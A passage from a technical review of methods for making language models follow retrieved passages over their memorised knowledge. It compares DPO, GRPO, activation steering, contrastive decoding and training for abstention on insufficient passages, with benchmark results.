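
### Why GRPO added little

The GRPO models learned what the training rewarded. With word overlap as the reward, the 1.5B model's F1 on HotpotQA rose from 44.2% to 56.3%. But four of the five GRPO recipes used HotpotQA's unedited passages, where an answer from memory gets the same reward as the same answer taken from the passage, so these recipes unsurprisingly taught the model little about conflicts between the passage and its memory.

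Gupta and Gupta tested another explanation, that the model rarely sampled a right answer to learn from. At least one of eight sampled answers was right for only 38.0% of the GRPO training questions, and 61.3% of the questions produced silent groups, in which every answer earns the same reward. They gave the model a supervised warm start on 200 examples and then ran the same GRPO recipe. The warm start raised the share of questions with at least one right sampled answer to 45.3% and the update rate on CounterFact by 2.3 points, but GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

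This doesn't rule out the explanation, because about 62% of the groups were still silent after the warm start. A better test would remove the silent groups, for example by resampling as DAPO does.

Silent groups are a less convincing explanation for the small gain from the recipe that rewarded the false answer directly. On the CounterFact test questions, which also contain conflicts, only 6.0% of groups were silent. If the training conflicts were similar, most groups gave the model something to learn from, yet it gained less than a point. CANOE gained far more from GRPO on synthetic questions, half of them with false passages. The small gain is therefore more likely due to the recipe's data or its short training of 200 steps than to GRPO itself.

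### The same attention heads

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 heads in 28 layers. If a head helps the model follow a passage, switching it off should lower the score of the passage's answer relative to the remembered one.

Gupta and Gupta switched off each head in turn, measured how far this gap fell, and listed the eight heads with the largest effect. They repeated the search from scratch in models trained with six of the nine recipes. The two GRPO models had the same top eight as the starting model, and the SFT and DPO models shared seven of the eight. Two random sets of eight heads would have 0.2 heads in common on average. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 576 heads, all eight were the same after every recipe they checked.

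These heads are fairly specific to conflicts. Switching off all eight reversed the model's preference between the two answers in 84.3% of conflict questions, but changed the result in only 0.8% of questions that needed recall alone. None of the eight were among the top eight heads for recall.

However, the overlap is weak evidence about the source of the gains. The GRPO models shared the most heads with the starting model, and their behaviour had hardly changed. Light training of any kind may barely change the ranking of heads, and a head can keep its rank while its effect grows. The size of the weight change is no better a guide, because the weights moved further in the models trained on ordinary questions than in the DPO models, whose behaviour changed much more.

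### A direction for following the passage

Better evidence comes from changing the model's internal state and watching its answers. At each token, every layer passes on a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which has 1,536 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Gupta and Gupta compared these vectors in the starting model, before any training:

1. They gave the model questions with conflicting passages and recorded the vector at the last token of each prompt, in layer 21.
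2. They averaged the vectors from questions where the model went on to give the passage's answer, and separately those where it gave the remembered answer.
3. They subtracted the second average from the first.

The result, d, is a difference-in-means direction. Steering adds a multiple of it to the model's vector h while the model writes its answer:

h′ = h + α · d

A positive α should push the model towards the passage and a negative one towards memory. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) before faithful answers and (1, 2) before stubborn ones. The direction is then (2, −1). Adding half of it to (1, 2) gives (2, 1.5), which is midway between the two averages.

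The researchers recalculated the direction in the trained models. Its cosine similarity with the original was between 0.915 and 0.984 in the 1.5B models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. It stayed above 0.968 at every checkpoint they tested during DPO. Meanwhile, the update rate on ConFiQA rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first 160 of 800 steps, which was 92% of the total gain, and finished at 96.1%.

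#### Adding and subtracting it

The next table shows the effect of moving the 1.5B models along the direction from the starting model, or along a random direction of the same length. Each score is the percentage of ConFiQA questions on which the model gave the passage's answer instead of the remembered one. Each model was tested on 131 to 137 questions that it could answer from memory.

| Model | Change | Along d | Random direction |
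|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Added | 56.9 | 46.0 |
| After DPO | Subtracted | 42.5 | 70.1 |
| After SFT on conflicts | Subtracted | 26.7 | 67.2 |

Gupta and Gupta take the second and third rows as evidence that the gains from training depend on a direction that existed before training. But subtracting that direction did more than undo the training, since it lowered the SFT model's score to 26.7%, below the 46.7% that the starting model scored without steering. If any model needs this direction to use a passage, subtracting it would lower a trained model's score even if the training had worked in some other way.

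Part of the drop also reflects a rise in answers that were neither clearly faithful nor clearly stubborn. These made up 41% of the DPO model's answers after the subtraction, compared with 27% after subtracting the random direction instead. By these figures, only about half of the lost faithful answers became stubborn ones.

The first row is more convincing, because adding the direction produced faithful answers without training. At α = 20, the starting model's score rose from 46.7% to 56.9%. The DPO model scored 75.9% on the same questions, so steering achieved 35% of the gain from DPO. Steering did not worsen any answer that was already faithful. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, a change within sampling error, and the model recalled facts without a passage about as well as before.

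Stronger steering didn't help much. At α = 30, it recovered 40% of the gain but moved the model's output probabilities too far from normal (a KL divergence of 0.170, above the researchers' limit of 0.1). At α = 40, the score began to fall.

The direction also poorly predicts which answers DPO will change. Among questions that the starting model didn't answer faithfully, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers was a better predictor than the model's position along the direction. That fits with the DPO loss being satisfied prematurely, which would lead DPO to switch to the faithful answer first on questions where the gap is smallest.

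#### More than one direction

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction differently, by comparing prompts that contain only a question with prompts that also contain a conflicting passage. They used the layer where the average vectors for the two kinds of prompt differed most in direction. In four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering along this direction raised the share of answers taken from the passage on NQ-Swap by 6.1 to 19.3 points. Steering the opposite way raised the share of answers from memory by 8.1 to 48.1 points.

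The direction worked on some other tasks without being recalculated. On RGB, a retrieval test with deliberately false documents, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 62.0% to 82.0%. On CRAG, where the retrieved pages are long, noisy or out of date, the score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%.

Steering can also damage answers that were already correct. Lou and colleagues tested this on questions that the model always answered correctly without a conflicting passage. Steering towards the passage lowered accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7% on four datasets. Steering towards memory also lowered it, to between 80.8% and 98.0%, although memory was the right source. Some of the loss must therefore come from steering itself, regardless of direction.

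They describe their direction as a preference between sources of knowledge. However, passages that agreed with the model's memory or were unrelated to the question gave similar directions, with cosines of 0.875 to 0.899. Much of the direction probably just represents that a passage is present, although the direction from conflicting passages steered answers best.

Gupta and Gupta also calculated a direction from whether a passage was present, and it was nearly unrelated to their main direction (cosine 0.146). Moving a model along either direction changed its answers in three of four tests, even when they removed the other direction from the model's vectors. A single direction therefore doesn't fully describe how a model uses a passage, and training could have changed something that neither direction measures.

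The paper's claim about existing machinery also applies only to chat models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, so the heads and the direction may have formed during that training rather than during pretraining.

### Does training weaken memory?

Training could make a model more faithful by increasing the passage's influence on its answers or by reducing the influence of its memory. Bi and colleagues examined the output probabilities after Context-DPO and found that the faithful token had a higher average score and was more often the model's first choice. They present this as the internal mechanism behind the improvement, but any training that made the answers more faithful would have the same effect on the output. The result therefore doesn't show whether the passage gained influence or memory lost it.

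Long and colleagues argue that the training makes the model rely less on its memorised knowledge. They ran their Copy-Paste models twice on each question, with and without the passage, and recorded the most probable tokens at every step. They counted a token as contextual if it appeared in the passage and as parametric if the model favoured it without the passage. After training, contextual tokens scored higher and peaked earlier in the response, while parametric tokens scored lower.

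Long and colleagues then plotted the activation vectors for both kinds of token in two dimensions. The parametric vectors had moved during training, but the contextual ones had barely changed position. They conclude that training lowers the model's confidence in its memory without changing how it processes the passage.

The token scores are less clear evidence for one side, since they changed for both kinds of token. A model trained to quote will also choose more words from the passage, regardless of what it has learned about memory. The map is weak evidence too, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances, and the researchers didn't alter the vectors to see whether the answers changed.

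They also suggest that copying works through induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. But of the eight heads that Gupta and Gupta found, only one was among the model's ten strongest induction heads, and the two most important for conflicts ranked 188th and 333rd out of 336. Gupta and Gupta tested short answers, though, and induction heads may matter more when a model quotes whole sentences.

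If memory does get weaker, the effect seems limited to the choice between the remembered answer and the passage's answer. Context-DPO left TruthfulQA scores almost unchanged, and steering barely affected recall without a passage. The remembered fact is still in the model, but the model gives it less often when a passage contradicts it.

#### Side effects of the wording

Preference training can also change which passages a model uses. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, followed Llama and OLMo models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on general-purpose data. At each stage, they measured how well a passage's features predicted whether the model would use it. SFT made all four models more likely to use passages that were short, fluent and worded like the question, without making their answers more accurate.

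DPO returned Llama-3.2-1B's preference for passages worded like the question to roughly its level before SFT, but strengthened that preference further in Llama-3.1-8B. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this difference to the preference data. The chosen responses in the larger model's data shared more words with the question than the rejected ones did, while the difference was slight in the smaller model's data. This explanation is tentative because the two models also differ in size and the pattern was less consistent on a fact-checking task.

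If it is right, Context-DPO's pairs should cause little trouble of this kind, because both completions follow the same template. Copy-Paste's pairs are riskier, because many compare a quotation with a paraphrase.

### How far untrained methods get

If a chat model already has much of what it needs to follow a passage, it might be possible to draw out that ability without training. Rewording the prompt does so in part. On the questions Gupta and Gupta used for steering, the opinion and instruction prompt of Zhou and colleagues scored 55.5%. The improvement was 30% of DPO's gain, nearly as much as steering achieved, and it required no access to the model's internals. Combining the prompt with steering scored 60.6%, but the improvement over the prompt alone could have been due to chance.

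Newer decoding methods build on context-aware decoding, which boosts tokens that the passage makes more likely. It uses the same strength α for every token, although a word such as "the" rarely needs correcting. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, set α separately at each step. They run the model with and without the passage and combine three measurements:

- how much the two sets of output probabilities differ (weight 0.5);
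- how much the activation vectors differ across all layers (0.3);
- how much the model's provisional prediction halfway through its layers differs from its final one (0.2).

The strength is 1.5 times the combined score, with a minimum of 0.1. On NQ-Swap with LLaMA3-8B, it averaged 0.84 on words belonging to the answer and 0.25 on function words.

The table shows the percentage of NQ-Swap questions for which the output exactly matched the passage's answer. AdaCAD is an earlier method that adjusts the strength based on how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

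| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 66.8 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 70.2 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4 | 82.4 | 85.3 | 89.6 |

The gains over ordinary decoding were larger on altered versions of PopQA and TriviaQA, reaching up to 28 points. The method also worked on LLaMA3-70B, which reached 92.5% on NQ-Swap. The exact values of the method's three weights matter little, since 17 other combinations gave results within one point of each other.

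#### Two contrasts instead of one

Factorised contrastive decoding, from *Two Views, Two Strengths*, changes what the model's prediction is compared with. Context-aware decoding removes the passage, and with it the instruction to use the passage. The newer method separates the two by running the model on three prompts. The first is the normal prompt. The second tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, and the third replaces the passage with one from another question. If ℓ, ℓ_D and ℓ_E are the log-probabilities of a token under these prompts, its score is

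ℓ + γ_D · (ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E · (ℓ − ℓ_E)

with γ_D = 1 and γ_E = 0.5. Here is an invented example for the passage about Taiwan.

| | Normal prompt | "Ignore the passage" | Another passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Taiwan" | −2.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.0 + 1.0 + 2.5 = 1.5 |
| "Germany" | −1.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −1.5 − 0.7 + 0 = −2.2 |

Ordinary decoding favours "Germany", but the combined score favours "Taiwan".

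The instruction gets the larger weight because its effect is mostly confined to cases where the passage contradicts the model's memory. When the two agreed, the effect of reversing the instruction was 59% smaller, while the effect of swapping the passage was only 31% smaller. A strong contrast on the instruction therefore does less harm to answers that were already right than one on the passage.

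Factorised decoding can avoid a kind of error that context-aware decoding makes. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man* and given a passage containing the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". The model already gave "Rashida Jones" a high probability without the passage, so the passage hardly raised it, and context-aware decoding chose "Zooey Rice" instead. Factorised decoding kept the right answer.

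Across six models, factorised decoding raised the average score by 7.2 points on counterfactual passages and 0.8 points on ordinary ones. Context-aware decoding raised the counterfactual score by 7.8 points but lowered the ordinary score by 2.1. On ConFiQA, which was not used to choose the settings, average F1 rose from 63.1% to 70.3% with factorised decoding and to 66.6% with context-aware decoding.

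Neither study includes a model trained with DPO, so a direct comparison isn't possible. Context-DPO's gains on ConFiQA look larger, although its models were trained on questions of the same kind.

The decoding methods are slower than a trained model, which answers at its normal speed. FIDES needs about twice the computation of ordinary decoding for every answer, and factorised decoding needs 3.1 times as much. However, an operator can turn off a decoding method for untrustworthy sources, whereas the effect of training stays in the weights.

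## Passages that are irrelevant, wrong or insufficient

The effect of training stays in the weights, so a trained model treats a bad passage like a good one unless it learned the difference from its training data. It can't learn this from Context-DPO's data, because the chosen completion in every pair gives the passage's answer. A model could satisfy all of these pairs by learning to repeat whatever the text states. It would then repeat outdated claims from a web page, a planted falsehood, or a name from a document about something else.

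One reply is that some uses require the model to follow the passage even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Bi and colleagues point to cases where the model's knowledge is outdated or missing, where users give explicit instructions, and where specialised applications depend on a closed set of documents. A lawyer who asks what notice period a contract sets wants the contract's figure, however unusual it is. Someone has already decided which document to use, and a model that answers from its own knowledge instead is faulty.

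The reply works for false passages but not for passages without an answer. If the contract doesn't mention a notice period, there is no answer in it for the model to use. The model can answer from memory or decline to answer, and a lawyer would presumably want it to decline. The reply also doesn't help when two passages disagree. Several teams have therefore tried to train models to judge the passage first, but the teams differ on what the model should do with a bad one.

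### Irrelevant passages

KnowPO, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2024, trains a model to use the supplied documents only if they answer the question, and otherwise to answer as it would have without them. The training targets two errors. In contextual ignorance, the model keeps its own answer even though a document answers the question. In contextual overinclusion, the model takes its answer from text that doesn't support that answer.

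The paper's example asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 2024 US presidential election. The model remembers Joe Biden.

| Documents in the prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Biden has withdrawn, Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee, and Mark Kelly may be her running mate | Harris | Biden (ignorance) |
| The same | Harris | Kelly (overinclusion) |
| Hubert Humphrey replaced Lyndon Johnson as the nominee in 1968 | Biden | Humphrey (overinclusion) |

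The last row shows the drawback of falling back on memory, since it trains the model to give an outdated answer.

Zhang and colleagues took their questions from SQuAD 2.0, whose annotators marked whether each passage answers each question. Every prompt contains four documents in random order. In a conflicting context, one document gives an answer that differs from the model's, one is on the same topic but doesn't answer the question, and two are on other topics. In an irrelevant context, two documents are on related topics, two on unrelated ones, and none answers the question. The conflicting answer may be true or invented by GPT-4, since it only has to differ from the model's memorised answer. GPT-4 also produced the overinclusion errors by picking plausible wrong answers from the documents.

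All completions follow one of two fixed wordings. Those that use the documents begin "Based on supplemental knowledge and my own understanding", and those from memory begin by stating that the documents don't answer the question. The fixed wordings keep the completions about equally long. Without them, the answers from memory were longer and the model learned to prefer those answers. Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese chat model, then gave the documents' answer 54.5% of the time instead of 80.6%. In two of the three kinds of pair, the completions use different wordings, so they differ from their first words. Much of the training signal in those pairs probably teaches the model to decide whether the documents answer the question before it gives an answer.

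Training on more ignorance pairs made the model follow documents more often, but irrelevant documents also misled it more often. Training on more overinclusion pairs from irrelevant contexts had the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues settled on equal numbers of the two types.

The table gives results on held-out SQuAD questions. Adherence is the share of answers that match the conflicting document. Robustness is the share that match the model's own earlier answer when every document is irrelevant. KAFT is the supervised method of Li and colleagues.

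| Training | Baichuan2-7B, adherence | Baichuan2-7B, robustness | Llama2-13B, adherence | Llama2-13B, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 9.8 | 52.7 | 12.0 |
| KAFT | 58.8 | 21.4 | 65.7 | 34.3 |
| SFT on KnowPO's data | 71.1 | 36.5 | 76.0 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then DPO (full KnowPO) | 80.6 | 38.8 | 76.1 | 44.6 |

The paper's headline improvement of "over 37%" is the relative rise from KAFT's 58.8% to KnowPO's 80.6% for Baichuan2. The same comparison gives 16% for Llama2. Most of the gain over the untrained models came from supervised fine-tuning on data with both kinds of context. DPO then added 9.6 points to Baichuan2's adherence, almost nothing to Llama2's, and about 2 points to each model's robustness. On two other test sets, DPO raised adherence more consistently, by 3.5 to 6.8 points.

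Irrelevant documents remained the harder problem. Even after training, both models dropped their own answers more than half the time when the documents didn't answer the question. On medical questions, Baichuan2 reached 96.2% adherence but only 24.1% robustness.

### False passages

KnowPO still rewards a false answer whenever a document states it. Retrieval preference optimisation (RPO) rewards the true answer instead, so it aims at factuality rather than faithfulness. Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) had a model answer each question with and without retrieved documents, and kept the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right. They used the right answer as the chosen completion, which was the answer given without documents if the documents had misled the model.

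Yan and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO doesn't suit such pairs. In the DPO derivation, the Z(x) terms cancel because both completions share a prompt, but here the model wrote one completion with documents in the prompt and the other without. One option, which KnowPO uses, is to treat both as if they came from the prompt with documents. The remembered answer may then start out very unlikely, because the documents support a different answer, and DPO may raise its probability without making it the model's preferred answer.

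RPO also scores both answers with the documents in the prompt, but it adds a term for the documents themselves. If D stands for the documents and |D| for their length in tokens, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x, D) / π_ref(y_w|x, D) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x, D) / π_ref(y_l|x, D) ] ± (β / |D|) log[ π(D|x) / π_ref(D|x) ] )

The last term has a plus sign when the documents led to the right answer and a minus sign when they misled the model. Training can therefore lower the loss by raising the probability the model assigns to helpful documents given the question, and lowering it for misleading ones. Dividing by |D| keeps long documents from outweighing short answers.

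Suppose the two answers contribute 1.0 to the sum inside σ, and the documents have become slightly more likely, so the last term has a magnitude of 0.1. If the documents were helpful, the sum is 1.1 and the loss is 0.287. If they were misleading, the sum is 0.9 and the loss is 0.341.

The added term contains neither answer, so it can affect the answers only indirectly. It changes the size of each DPO step and updates weights that the model also uses to read the documents.

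The next table shows accuracy for LLaMA2-7B, trained only on Natural Questions. In the last column, every retrieved document is wrong.

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB | PopQA, wrong documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 91.6 | 18.6 |
| SFT | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 94.6 | 19.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 19.3 |
| SFT, then RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 97.3 | 23.5 |

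RPO beat DPO by 1.0 to 5.9 points with ordinary retrieval. When the models were given only wrong documents, DPO was no better than supervised fine-tuning, while RPO gained 4.9 points over the untrained model. Yan and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 26.3%, but the RPO model still answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly. Some of its errors must come from questions whose answers it had never learned.

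Rewarding a model for correct answers has a limit that better training can't remove. Researchers know the right answer during training, but afterwards the model has to rely on signs such as how plausible the document looks and how confident it is in its own answer. These signs are misleading when the model is confident but its knowledge is out of date.

### Distrust that goes too far

A model can also learn to disregard good text. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called MIST. (The paper's method is called SCOPE, but it is unrelated to the summarisation method of the same name by Duong and colleagues.) MIST has 1,000 questions, mostly from existing sets on mathematics, science and general reasoning, and presents each one in four ways. In one question, the model must choose the best value from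 packs of 8 items for $14, 3 for $6 and 24 for $36. The answer is the 24-pack, at $1.50 an item.

| Condition | Text added to the question |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Misleading | A solutions PDF marks the 3-pack as correct |
| Correct | A solutions PDF marks the 24-pack as correct |
| Irrelevant | The handout is a draft and lacks this entry |

The main measure is the flip rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly in the clean condition that the model gets wrong in the misleading one. It was 10.5% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The apparent source of the hint made a large difference. Untrained Qwen3-4B flipped on 60.9% of questions when the wrong answer appeared to come from an answer key, but on 14.3% when it was presented as a user's belief.

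To make the preference pairs, Sun and colleagues ran each model on 5,000 other questions and looked for ones that it got wrong because of a misleading hint. The rejected completion is the model's wrong response, and the chosen one is usually its correct response to the clean question. They attached the same pair to all four versions of the prompt and gave each version a quarter of the weight in the ordinary DPO loss. The table compares this method with a warning in the prompt, with SFT on the same prompts and chosen responses, and with DPO on the misleading prompts alone.

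| Model | Training | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| | None, with a warning | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| | SFT | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| | DPO, misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| | DPO, all four | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
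| | None, with a warning | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| | SFT | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| | DPO, misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| | DPO, all four | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

After DPO on misleading prompts alone, Llama answered 70.9% of questions correctly without a hint but only 56.4% with a correct hint, so it had apparently learned to contradict hints, including correct ones. This is the reverse of the objection to Context-DPO, but the cause would be the same. If the added text is always of one kind, a model can satisfy every pair by treating all added text alike.

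Using all four conditions prevented this damage. The method roughly halved Qwen's flip rate but reduced Llama's by only about a third, though Sun and colleagues write that it roughly halved both. A warning in the prompt achieved most of the reduction for both models. The advantage of the balanced training is that it didn't lower accuracy in the other conditions.

A possible weakness is that the chosen response is the same in all four conditions, and the model usually wrote it without seeing any hint. A model could therefore fit the preference pairs by ignoring every hint. The scores suggest that the models didn't learn to do this. A correct hint raised Llama's score by 9.0 points before training and by 8.0 points after.

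The questions in MIST contain everything needed to answer them, so a model can check a hint by working out, for example, the price per item. It can't work out from the question alone whether the United States fought Taiwan. Sun and colleagues also point out that following the added text counts as a failure in their test, whereas it is usually the desired behaviour in work on knowledge conflicts. Their results are therefore more relevant to how to balance preference data than to which passages a model should believe.

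### Passages that contradict each other

When retrieved passages disagree, no answer is faithful to all of them. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) train models on such cases and on conflicts between a passage and the model's memory. Their questions come from ConflictBANK, which supplies one document supporting the true answer and three supporting false ones. The false documents contain misinformation, describe a different time, or rely on an ambiguous name.

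The documents in the prompt depend on the type of conflict and on whether the model can answer the question from memory.

| Conflict | Model's memory is right | Model's memory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Between passages | The true document and one to three false ones | The same |
| Between passage and memory | One to three false documents | The true document |

The true answer always earns the reward. Following the majority of documents often fails because up to three false documents may contradict the true one. A model could do well by answering from memory when its confidence is high and otherwise looking for the best-supported answer. The prompt includes similar advice.

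Ma and colleagues trained with GRPO and found that when they mixed the two types of conflict, the one that produced larger advantages dominated the updates. ReCon compares the average size of the advantages at each step and gives extra attempts to the type that is falling behind. It spends them on questions where every attempt failed, which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from. Each extra attempt resumes a failed one from a point where the model's uncertainty rose sharply. ReCon picks failed attempts in which the model was unsure and gave the right answer a relatively high probability.

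The table gives F1 scores on ConflictBANK for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Between passages | Passage and memory | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, both types mixed | 78.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| GRPO, conflicts between passages first | 70.8 | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| GRPO, conflicts with memory first | 79.7 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

Extra computation doesn't explain ReCon's lead, since ReCon still scored 82.4 when both methods could make at most eight attempts per question. On RAMDocs, a separate set of conflicting documents, ReCon scored 58.7 and GRPO scored 53.3.

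Training the model on one type and then the other made it worse at the first. If DPO behaves similarly, a model that compares sources well could lose some of that ability in a later round of Context-DPO, whose passages conflict only with the model's memory.

### Insufficient passages

In all these methods, the model is supposed to answer almost every question. PFaithBench, which a different team of Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether a model also abstains when it should. Each question appears twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that doesn't. The prompt instructs the model to answer only from the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it can't.

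One question is in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage includes the phrase "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient passage leaves out "in Massachusetts in 1852" but is otherwise the same. For questions like this, a language model rewrote the passages and two postgraduate students discarded rewrites that still gave away the answer. For questions that need several passages, the researchers replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one.

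Over-answering is the share of insufficient passages for which the model gives an answer, and over-abstention is the share of sufficient passages for which it abstains. Strict accuracy is the share of questions on which the model answers correctly when given the sufficient passage and abstains when given the insufficient one, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of 39 models lean towards over-answering, but the averages in their results table give 34. The 39 include 12 models counted twice, once with step-by-step thinking and once without. Thinking often made over-answering worse. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate from 27.9% to 56.6%, while over-abstention fell from 6.4% to 2.1%. But it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's over-answering from 32.1% to 17.3%, and with thinking that model had the highest strict accuracy of all, 64.4%.

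The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers encourages guessing, because it often gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. They also link over-answering to memory. But only 15% to 41% of the unsupported answers, depending on the model family, matched the expected answer. This range somewhat understates the role of memory, because it excludes facts the model remembered wrongly, and true ones where the benchmark expects a false answer. Even so, many of the answers were probably guesses.

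PFaithBench tests how well recent models handle knowledge conflicts, using 791 questions from ConFiQA. Qwen3.6-27B with thinking answered 89.6% correctly from the original passages and 54.2% from the counterfactual ones, the highest counterfactual score of any model tested. With the counterfactual passages, it abstained on only 4.1% of the questions and answered about 42% incorrectly. The scoring doesn't separate answers based on the model's prior knowledge from other mistakes, and faulty edits in ConFiQA may make some of the incorrect answers defensible.

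#### Training a model to abstain

Zhang and colleagues then trained four small models with GRPO rather than preference pairs. When the passage was insufficient, the reward was 1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. When the passage was sufficient, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining.

One experiment tested whether the sufficient and insufficient passages need to come from the same questions. In two mismatched versions of the data, the sufficient passages came from one source and the insufficient ones from another. One source had multi-hop questions and the other had single-hop questions, which need only one fact. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

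| Training data | Multi-hop: over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy | Single-hop: over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 30.0 | 45.4 | 6.0 | 39.5 |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4 | 2.6 | 27.4 | 1.4 | 61.7 | 31.5 |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 83.2 | 1.1 | 14.7 |
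| Both passages for each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 61.0 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 75.3 |

When every multi-hop training example had an insufficient passage, the model abstained on 95.6% of answerable multi-hop questions. It had learned to abstain based on the type of question rather than on whether the passage contained the answer. Matched passages prevent this shortcut, and with them strict accuracy on multi-hop questions rose from 30.0% to 61.0%. The shortcut was weaker in other models. After training on the same mismatched data, Qwen3-4B abstained on only 9.6% of answerable multi-hop questions, fewer than before training.

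Strict accuracy was generally highest when half of the examples were insufficient. When all the examples were sufficient, both Llama models answered almost every question, whatever the passage contained. A reward that penalised wrong answers and abstentions equally led to a similar pattern.

#### What this implies for Context-DPO

Zhang and colleagues didn't test a model trained with Context-DPO, so what follows is an inference. Context-DPO's data contain no insufficient passages or abstentions, and neither did the training set that made the Llama models answer everything. DPO probably reduces abstention less than GRPO did, because the GRPO reward penalised abstention, whereas both completions in a Context-DPO pair are answers and the loss doesn't involve "I don't know". Training could still make abstention rarer by making template answers more likely after any passage.

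ConFiQA has no unanswerable questions, so it could not reveal such a problem, and a test on its own passages can rank a worse model higher. After mismatched training on sufficient single-hop and insufficient multi-hop passages, Llama-3.1-8B answered 52.7% of the counterfactual ConFiQA questions correctly, compared with 47.0% after matched training. But it also answered 85.2% of the questions when the passage was insufficient, compared with 12.3% after matched training.

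Preference pairs could include the missing cases without changing the DPO loss. For each ConFiQA question, one pair would keep the counterfactual passage and the faithful answer. Another would remove the disputed fact from the passage, prefer an abstention and reject the remembered answer. Keeping the rest of the passage the same would prevent the model from recognising insufficient examples by their source, and KnowPO's results suggest making the abstention about as long as the answers. Adding ConFiQA's original passages would also help, because a model could currently satisfy every pair by choosing whichever answer contradicts its memory.
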